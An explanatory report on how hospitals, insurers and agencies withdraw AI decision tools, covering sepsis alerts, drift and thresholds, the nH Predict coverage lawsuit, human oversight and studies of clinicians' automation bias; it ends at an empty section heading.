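# Shutting down and rolling back AI tools used in clinical and institutional decisions

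## What it means to withdraw an AI tool from a decision process

Hospitals, insurers, benefit agencies and other institutions use AI tools to help make some of their routine decisions. An AI tool here means software that produces a score, classification, recommendation or draft that people or procedures in an organisation use to decide. The organisation that uses the tool is its deployer, and the supplier is often a different company. Withdrawal means taking the tool out of use, wholly or partly, temporarily or permanently. A deployer may withdraw a tool because its accuracy has fallen, an update has gone wrong, its warnings take up more attention than their usefulness justifies, or the problem it addressed no longer exists.

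An AI tool in daily institutional use is hard to remove because other software depends on it, staff have arranged their work around it, and managers have written rules that assume it. One example is the alert software that many hospitals use to watch for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals use these alerts because sepsis is hard to spot early and treatment works better the sooner it starts.

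### One alert, from data feed to policy

In December 2022, UC San Diego Health switched on a sepsis alert named COMPOSER in its two emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe the system in enough detail to trace an alert from start to finish.

A cloud platform keeps a running list of the patients in the department and pulls their latest data from the electronic health record once an hour. A neural network then uses their laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and medication to score each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the model returns "indeterminate", a feature the developers added to reduce false alarms.

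A score has no effect until somebody chooses an alert threshold, the score above which the tool issues a warning. The San Diego team chose one meant to catch 80% of sepsis cases. The platform writes the score and the main factors behind it into the patient's record, and a warning appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold. The nurse picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment or work-up already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Each answer silences the warning for eight or twelve hours. This routine relies on written policy, here the sepsis "bundle", a fixed set of steps that includes lactate tests, blood cultures, fluids and intravenous antibiotics within three hours.

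The tool has six layers: data feed, model, threshold, screen display, staff routine and policy. Suppose an engineer switches off only the model. The hourly data extraction probably continues until somebody stops it, and the threshold and warning template stay in place. Since no new scores arrive, no warning appears, and a nurse who opens a chart sees just what she would see if the patient's risk were low. Nurses also keep the habits they learned in training before the launch, and those used to a prompt may go on waiting for one. The bundle rightly stays in force, because the hospital had it before the alert.

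At Ochsner Health, a Louisiana hospital network, some of the tools built around a sepsis model are also used without it. Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues (2023) report in *Alert to Action* that staff supplemented the model, supplied by the electronic-record company Epic, with separate warnings for doctors and nurses, a shared checklist with a timer, and a protocol that let nurses order lactate tests themselves. They did not use the model in the emergency department, where triage yields too little data for it. Instead, an intake nurse there fills in a short questionnaire when a patient's vital signs are abnormal, and positive answers can lead to the same checklist and timer. Fixler and colleagues see this design as an advantage for upgrades, because a later model can work with the existing tools without a rebuild. The design also means that a hospital can remove the model and keep most of what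 it built.

It is hard to separate a model's benefit from the benefit of everything around it. At San Diego, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital in the five months after launch, against a projected 11.4% without the alert. But the launch also brought education sessions, regular feedback to nurses and fresh attention to sepsis. The study compared periods before and after launch, without randomisation, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. A manager could not tell from those figures how switching off the model alone would affect mortality. The wider literature has the same problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review from 2026, concludes that the value of such models depends heavily on who receives the alert, what threshold prompts escalation and whether staff can manage the load.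 It also finds that published studies cover these questions inconsistently.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, another 2026 review, lists four ways besides pop-ups that a tool can reach its users: a score on a dashboard that staff consult when they like, a worklist of high-risk patients, a link to a ready-made set of orders, and a message to a particular team. The route affects what people notice after a withdrawal. Someone will probably notice a missing pop-up, but if a pharmacy worklist stops updating, staff may just think it is a quiet day.

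### Accuracy, thresholds and shift

Arguments about withdrawing a tool lean on a few measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's warnings that turn out to be right, and it depends on how common the condition is as well as on the software:

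positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A tool at the University of Wisconsin's health system screens hospital patients for opioid misuse. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, based on 100 patient encounters, a sample small enough that the true sensitivity could be as low as 66%. If those figures hold and 100 of every 1,000 patients misuse opioids, the tool correctly flags 93 of them and wrongly flags 72 of the other 900. Its positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is then 56%. If only 20 in 1,000 patients misuse opioids, the same software correctly flags about 19 and wrongly flags about 78, and its positive predictive value drops to 19%.

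Earlier testing of COMPOSER found a positive predictive value of 20.1% at the chosen threshold, so about four in five warnings were false. The alert produced about 235 warnings a month in San Diego, of which about 47 would have been correct at that rate. Whether this is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false warning, so a low predictive value alone does not show that a tool is unacceptable. It is more concerning when sensitivity is also low. For example, earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the first version of Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% among admitted patients.

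Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but produces more false warnings. The deployer often sets this threshold. Epic's second sepsis model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation, but each health system chooses its own. Two hospitals with the same software can therefore have quite different alerts, and one may have good reason to stop using it while the other continues.

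Dataset shift is a change in patients, cases or records that makes current data differ from the data used to develop the tool. The fall from 100 cases to 20 in the opioid example would be one form. In *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*, Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of performance "model drift" and name changes in patient populations, data collection and medical practice as causes. The San Diego team monitors for drift with a dashboard that tracks the median of every input, and recalculates sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. A fall below preset limits would trigger retraining, which had not happened by the time the team published.

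### From restriction to recall

A deployer with doubts about a tool can do several things short of scrapping it. From the mildest to the strongest, the options are:

- Restriction: the tool goes on running in some settings and not in others. Ochsner's decision to keep the model out of its emergency departments has this form, though Ochsner made it at the outset rather than in response to a fault.
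- Pause: a temporary stop, during which the deployer keeps the tool ready to resume. The model may go on scoring live data without showing the results to users, an arrangement known as silent running. San Diego used it before launch, with physicians reviewing the hidden output, and it would serve as well for testing a tool during a pause.
- Rollback: a return to an earlier version of the tool, with the settings and data feeds that belonged to it.
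- Retirement: the planned and permanent removal of the tool from use.
- Recall: the supplier withdraws the product, and the decision reaches deployers whose own results gave them no reason to stop.

In *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a staged "safe exit". They argue that rules for medical AI concentrate on approving updates and need a matching process for withdrawal, or governance will be biased towards improvement alone. When monitoring and follow-up checks show a lasting risk that cannot be reduced, the deployer would first restrict the tool to defined contexts ("conditional suspension"), then roll back to a previously validated version. The last step would be decommissioning or recall.

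Their example is an imaginary sepsis model in an intensive care unit. Clinicians begin to see fewer alerts for high-risk patients, and monitoring shows that the scores have become less reliable for certain groups. The hospital reviews recent charts to confirm the problem, and the developer recalibrates the model under a plan agreed beforehand. The exit begins only if recalibration fails. That order is open to question because the fault is missed warnings, and nothing stops or restricts the tool during the chart review and repair. "Conditional suspension" does not solve this because it means partial use, and there is no separate stage for a full temporary stop.

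The proposal appears in a viewpoint article, and Lee and colleagues report no hospital that has tried it. They acknowledge that links between the model and the health record can slow a return to an earlier version, and that a sudden change can endanger patients if clinicians have adapted to the newer one. They therefore call for planning the withdrawal in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review of legal and ethical problems in that specialty, also calls for a rollback plan for high-risk tools.

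Sometimes the problem has to be fixed outside the software. The chief information officer of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio told Becker's Hospital Review, for *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, that the hospital had relaunched its service-desk chatbot instead of dropping it. She attributed the poor service to missing operational processes and a failed opt-out, and rolling back the model would have done little to fix either.

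Retiring an AI tool affects the deployer's own systems more than any other form of withdrawal. The Australian government's standard for AI in public agencies uses *Decommission* to mean shutting down the entire production system, as distinct from retiring a model. *Statement 41* of the standard requires an agency that shuts a system down to disable its dedicated computing resources, wipe or repurpose machines, and preserve the records needed for later audits.

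### Retirement and removal for poor performance

Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, count ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Some of the deployments replaced an earlier version with a better one. A central committee vets each tool, and a sub-committee for each application keeps meeting after launch to review the tool's performance.

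Liao and colleagues use "retirement" only for taking a tool out of live use because the organisation no longer needs it. They treat removal for errors or poor performance as a separate event, and they call it a non-deployment when a tool fails its checks before reaching patient care. They say they define the terms strictly to bring some objectivity to endorsements, approvals and the management of IT changes.

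Their example of a retirement is a model that predicted unusually crowded days in one hospital's emergency department. Managers used the forecast to decide whether to call in an extra doctor. Over time, average patient numbers rose and the hospital put more doctors on every day, so the call-in shift lost its purpose. The model had been performing properly, but there was no longer a decision for it to inform.

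The distinction matters in practice because when a tool is removed for errors, somebody has to find out how long the errors went on and whom they affected. A retirement like that one gives no obvious reason to reopen old decisions. Looser wording can obscure which of the two happened. Sendak, Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, summarise the Wisconsin tally as ten integrations, two decommissions and one decision not to integrate, which doesn't show whether the two decommissioned tools had failed.

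The Wisconsin record, however, covers only easy withdrawals. Liao and colleagues describe no removal of a live tool for poor performance, so their tally cannot show how well the committee would handle one. They also concede that the committee may miss some models that suppliers build into larger products without marketing them as algorithms. The hospital could not withdraw these tools because it would not know it had them.

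### Stopping, restoring and repairing

Health researchers call ending an established practice de-implementation. *So what?*, a review of research on how health services adopt new practices, reports early evidence that de-implementation takes active effort and local champions, much as introducing a practice does. It also reports that almost 40% of evidence-based programmes in US state health departments ended when they should have continued. *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes* treats de-implementation as unlearning, which happens when people either reject the old practice or replace it with another. Suddenly switching off an alert provides neither route to unlearning, because staff have not rejected the alert and nothing has replaced it.

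Withdrawal therefore involves three separate tasks. The first, stopping the tool, is technical, and in San Diego it would mean making sure that no score or warning reached a nurse. The second is restoring the earlier way of working. Those nurses would need another way to catch sepsis early, perhaps a questionnaire like Ochsner's, and they would need to be told plainly that a chart without a warning no longer indicates anything about the patient's risk. The third is repairing what the tool has already done, which would mean tracing the patients whose care it affected, since some effects outlast the software. A hospital could have very little evidence to start from, because Boussina and colleagues did not study how the alert affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

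## How an advisory tool comes to control the decision

Many AI tools in hospitals, insurers and agencies formally have an advisory role. They supply a score or suggestion, which a nurse, doctor or caseworker has the authority to accept or reject. Decision control is the practical power to settle a case, whoever has the formal authority. It can pass from people to a tool without any change in job descriptions. A deployer that overlooks this may switch off a tool and expect staff to keep deciding cases as before, even though they had stopped deciding some of them.

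### From suggestion to rule

An advisory tool often begins to control decisions when staff see its output before forming their own opinion. The output becomes the default, and a nurse considers whether she has a reason to disagree with it instead of what the patient needs. A form with the recommended answer already filled in strengthens the effect, because staff can agree with one click. Experiments also show that people sometimes follow machine output when it is wrong.

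A tool that orders a worklist has a less visible kind of control. Suppose a pharmacist has time to review 40 charts in a shift, and software ranks 200 patients by risk. She can disagree with the software about any of the 40 she reviews, but she never forms a view on the other 160 because the ranking determined that she wouldn't review them. The override log will show nothing unusual about those patients, since nobody had a recommendation to reject.

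Disagreeing with a tool can also take more work than agreeing with it. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes clinicians who must acknowledge alerts about things they already know, check the data behind a risk score and explain any departure from a recommendation. Some organisations track override rates, and clinicians there may feel they have more to explain when they ignore the tool than when they follow it. Following it then seems safer, particularly if nobody has settled whether responsibility for a bad result lies with the clinician, the organisation or the software. Even a doctor who thinks the tool is mediocre may follow it at the end of a long shift to avoid typing an explanation. The article is a perspective piece that draws on other people's research, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often.

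Managers add to the pressure when they base targets on the tool's predictions. A forecast of how long patients will stay is useful for planning beds. But once a manager asks each team why its patients stayed longer than forecast, staff have a reason to make decisions that match the forecast. This also makes the deployer's accuracy checks less reliable, because the forecast will look more accurate as staff work to make it come true.

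Finally, the organisation may write the score into policy, for example with a rule that every patient who scores above 60 gets a same-day review and everyone else waits. Staff cannot apply such a rule without the score, whereas they could still use San Diego's sepsis bundle without the alert, which it predates. By then the organisation may also have reassigned the people who used to assess patients by hand.

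This sequence is pieced together from separate cases, and a tool can skip stages. For example, a worklist tool may control a great deal on its first day, before anyone has set a target or rewritten a policy.

### A trial of an alert that was hard to refuse

The difficulty of overriding a tool is the part of this sequence that researchers can most easily test. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial that tested it. The software used a fixed rule rather than AI, but the warning would have constrained prescribers in the same way if a model had produced it.

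The interaction was between warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding. Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres to receive the new alert or to a control group that did not. The alert was called "nearly hard-stop" because it came close to blocking the order altogether, whereas prescribers can click past an ordinary drug warning. The researchers counted a response as the desired one if, within ten minutes of the alert, the clinician had not reordered the drug that triggered it.

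Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. This is a large effect for a change to an ordering screen, and clinicians had the same formal authority to prescribe in both groups.

The trial ended early, after about six months, because the alert had delayed urgently needed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The rule was correct about the interaction but wrong for these patients, whose doctors had reasons to want the drug at once.

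The trial covered one pair of drugs and one unusually forceful alert, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a risk score that clinicians can quickly dismiss. It does show that an organisation can greatly change decisions by making one answer difficult to enter. It also shows that high compliance is a poor measure of success, because the alert was working very well by that measure alone.

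### When the supplier sets the terms

Control can also move from the deployer to the supplier. Epic, for instance, recommends a sepsis threshold, but its customers can set a different one. A large hospital with its own analysts can test other values, while a small one will probably accept the recommendation. Epic then in effect chooses how many of the small hospital's patients a nurse will be told to look at.

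Updates raise the same problem. If 8% of a hospital's patients score above the threshold and a new version of the model raises the share to 12%, warnings go up by half although the hospital has changed neither its threshold nor its policy. If the supplier runs the software on its own servers, the new version may arrive without anyone at the hospital installing it. The local committee still has formal authority over the tool, but the supplier effectively decides when warnings increase.

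The shift from advice to control goes furthest when the supplier also provides the staff. naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays, began reviewing that care for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019. A subsidiary of the insurer's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. For those ten months, the insurer relied on an outside company for its reviewers, procedures and software. naviHealth sells the same services to other insurers. To stop using the software, an insurer in that position would have to persuade its contractor to work differently or build its own review department.

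### The dispute over nH Predict

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, is at the centre of the best-known legal dispute over who controls an AI-assisted decision. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function the patient will regain and where similar patients went afterwards. HEALTH CARE un-covered, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, puts the database behind these comparisons at about six million patients.

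In November 2023 the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota over its alleged use of an AI tool. One was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to the complaint, as summarised in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*, the tool's rigid predictions overrode the judgment of patients' own doctors, and the company kept using it because so few members appeal. The same week, an investigation by the news site STAT reported that employees had come under pressure to use the technology to cut costs.

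HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, alleges that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, individual stays could vary more, but stays longer than predicted would have to be offset by shorter ones. Either way, an employee with that target has much less discretion than her job description suggests.

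The company denies that the tool makes any decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour, supported by declarations from two witnesses. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but may not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company says these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation, the approval of care before it begins, in May 2023. This only restricted the tool's use, because coordinators continued to use it for stays already under way.

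For those continuing stays, UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of each medical necessity review, though it says they choose the final date using their clinical judgment. This role is narrower than the one the plaintiffs describe, but the review date still affects when a patient first risks losing coverage, because at each review a coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a physician who can end it. Even if physicians decided every referred case independently, the software could largely determine when those cases reached them. If the reported 1% target was real, coordinators also had a reason to refer a patient whose stay was about to exceed the prediction.

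The plaintiffs' figure of a "90% error rate" is weaker evidence than it sounds. It comes from the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800 denials. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common in the industry. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed prior-authorisation denials in 2023. It also cites a federal finding that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing care were overturned, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth handled. These rates suggest a problem with how insurers deny this kind of care, but the two-point gap is very little evidence about nH Predict in particular.

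A before-and-after comparison has a similar weakness. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a Senate investigation confirmed that the insurer's denial rate for post-acute claims "more than doubled" after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer acquired new reviewers and procedures at the same time as the software. As with San Diego's sepsis alert, the comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of the other changes.

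In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare, as The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. He let two contract claims continue, so the case now depends on whether the company kept a promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

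A discovery order from March 2026 shows what evidence the court considers relevant to that question. The company must produce documents on whether its designers meant nH Predict to replace physicians' judgment, on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. It must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. It may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. This seems sensible, because performance reviews would show what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25 days when the software predicted 17, while the source code could only show how the software arrived at 17. The court expressly did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations.

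No court had answered that question by autumn 2026. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the company substituted nH Predict for the claims review it had promised. The company wanted to raise the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has on file, as a defense. On 1 September the magistrate judge allowed it to amend its pleadings and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case still covers only the named plaintiffs.

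An earlier schedule, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting class certification and about 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because the court also told the parties in its September ruling to propose extensions. In a similar case against another insurer, Cigna, the plaintiffs asked a California federal court on 30 October to approve a class of three million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

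### The argument over human review

UnitedHealth's defence depends on the physician at the end of the process, and many policies on automated decisions similarly depend on human oversight. Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, argues that such policies often give a false sense of security. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

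Green reviews research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that they mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and they override it in the wrong cases. From this he infers that the policies do harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool. The agency and the supplier can then answer criticism by pointing to the official who made the final decision. Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the tool.

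The official can then become what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term, from *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and pilots who had long relied on automation suddenly had to fly in confusing conditions. Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors.

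A hospital can create the same position with an ordinary override button. If a nurse dismisses a warning that turns out to be correct, the log records her name and the time. The log also records her name each time she accepts a false warning, which may happen 50 times in a week, but it does not record who chose the threshold that triggered those warnings.

The best reply to Green is a case where reviewers did catch the tool's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline where call workers saw a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report. A technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the caller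 and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

Human review is also needed more generally because no model takes account of everything. The four patients in the Strom trial needed someone who could see that their cases were exceptions. Without a reviewer, a faulty tool would have no check at all. The reviewer's powers matter too. UnitedHealth's rule that coordinators may approve but not deny is a good design on its face, because it lets a prediction speed up a favourable decision but requires a physician for an unfavourable one.

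Green's objection still holds in a weaker form. The hotline shows that oversight can work when staff have independent information and a real chance to use it, but not that it works wherever a policy requires it. A medical director who receives a file organised around a predicted discharge date may be in a much worse position than a worker who has just spoken to the caller. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical, and a deployer can investigate it for each tool. Until it does, the reviewer's presence is weak evidence that people control the decision.

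### Finding out what the tool settles

An organisation must know which decisions a tool really settles before it can hand them back to people. Job descriptions won't tell it, and staff may not know either, since someone who agrees with the tool all day can sincerely believe that she is exercising judgment. Several signs are visible from outside:

- Overrides are much rarer than the tool's errors. About four in five of San Diego's sepsis warnings were probably false, so if nurses there passed nearly all of them to a doctor, they would be relaying the alert instead of assessing it. An override rate near zero is less worrying for a tool that is almost always right.
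- Staff spend too little time on each case to have read the file. The complaint against Cigna alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second.
- Decisions cluster around the tool's numbers. If the threshold is 25, patients who score 24 and 26 are nearly alike, so a sharp difference in their treatment suggests that the threshold is settling their cases. A pile of coverage denials on the predicted discharge date would suggest the same.
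- Outcomes change after a software update although the mix of cases has not.
- Targets, staff appraisals or written policies refer to the score, or staff explain their decisions in the tool's wording.
- Cases that the tool ranks low receive no human attention at all.

The most direct test of a tool's influence is to hide its output for a random sample of cases, have staff decide them unaided, and compare those decisions with the ones staff made after seeing the output. If the decisions hardly differ, the tool's output may match good judgment or add little. If they differ a lot, the tool is influencing the outcome, and the deployer has to find out which set of decisions was better.

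Modi identifies tracking overrides as one of the pressures that push clinicians towards following the tool, so a deployer that collects override rates should keep them out of individual appraisals. Otherwise staff may start overriding cases just to make their rate look respectable, and the rate will no longer be informative.

The findings determine what a withdrawal has to include. If naviHealth switched off nH Predict, its medical directors would have the same formal power to deny coverage as before, but the 1,500 or so coordinators who handle continuing stays would need another basis for choosing review dates. Managers would also have to drop any target based on predicted days, because coordinators who remember the usual forecast for a broken hip could keep meeting the target without the software.

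## Automation bias and faults that go unnoticed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Because of this bias, a deployer cannot safely assume that complaints and overrides will rise when a tool fails, even though the people who use it every day seem best placed to notice.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls commission and omission. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong output. For example, a doctor who suspects heart failure sees a high score for pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics instead. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a nurse who would have worried about a feverish, confused patient sees no sepsis warning on the chart and moves on.

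### Why careful people follow a faulty tool

Staff learn to trust a tool from the many cases in which it is right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and an alert issues 80 warnings and catches 16 of them. Only four of the 920 patients without a warning have sepsis, so a nurse who assumes that such patients don't have it is right 99.6% of the time. Now suppose a broken data feed makes the alert catch only 8 cases, with the same number of false warnings. The nurse's assumption is still right 98.7% of the time. The alert now misses 12 septic patients instead of four, but the nurse would have great difficulty noticing the change from her own shifts.

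Some of this trust is justified. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

Checking also takes attention, which is limited when staff are busy. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and military work traced both over-reliance and failure to verify advice to how people divide their attention. Greengrass adds that interruptions and handovers break up clinicians' reasoning and add to what they must remember. Checking every score from scratch also takes time away from other patients.

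Some outputs are much harder to check than others. When software draws a box around a possible polyp, the doctor can look inside the box. A sepsis score of 71 gives her nothing similar to inspect, and checking a suggested diagnosis requires much of the reasoning she would have done without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to output more when it is harder to check, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

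### Trials of wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who should have been hard to mislead, because all had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

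*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received AI advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 76.1% and 90.5%. Participants did not have to open the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial first appeared as a preprint, and the journal NEJM AI has since published it.

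The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of the good advice that the other group received on the same three cases. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that the training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice.

In the preprint *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone, which measured unaided performance, and then six with AI input. One randomly assigned group saw all the model's scores, including wrong ones. The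 researchers used a real model's errors by choosing cases it had got wrong.

On the conditions the model misjudged, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong score. Unneeded treatments rose from 40% to 55% of cases where the patient did not have the condition, and missed treatments rose from 31% to 41% of cases where the patient did. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but this comparison was exploratory and had no statistical test. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain some of the overall fall in accuracy, though the whole survey took only about 20 minutes.

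Both experiments used far more errors than a working tool should make. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, used a language model's own mistakes instead. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions and could change each answer after seeing the model's answer and the sources it cited. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

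Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 decisions where the model gave a wrong one. Whether they kept it seems to have depended largely on the sources the model cited. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought some did. The study did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been readier to see support for another. Still, a reference that appears to support a wrong answer could easily lead a careful reader to accept it.

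Errors of omission are harder to study because there is no bad advice to point to. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors. But the result fits older findings on computer-aided detection. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught without the software.

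### Experience and explanations

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

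The least experienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the tool's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but a department that relied on its senior radiologists to catch a faulty tool would still have misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. As Sánchez points out, these percentages do not predict what would happen in a clinic, because no deployed system is wrong 30% of the time and no patient depended on the readings.

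In a 2023 randomised vignette study, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians by giving them something to check. They gave clinicians predictions from systematically biased models, some with visual explanations. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy and the explanations did not remove the effect.

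Later work has mostly made explanations look less useful as a safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In Chanda's study, cited sources made physicians more likely to adopt both correct and wrong advice. This is probably because fluent explanations of right and wrong answers look alike. The reader can tell them apart only by checking the patient's data, which the explanation was supposed to make unnecessary.

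### When people do catch the errors

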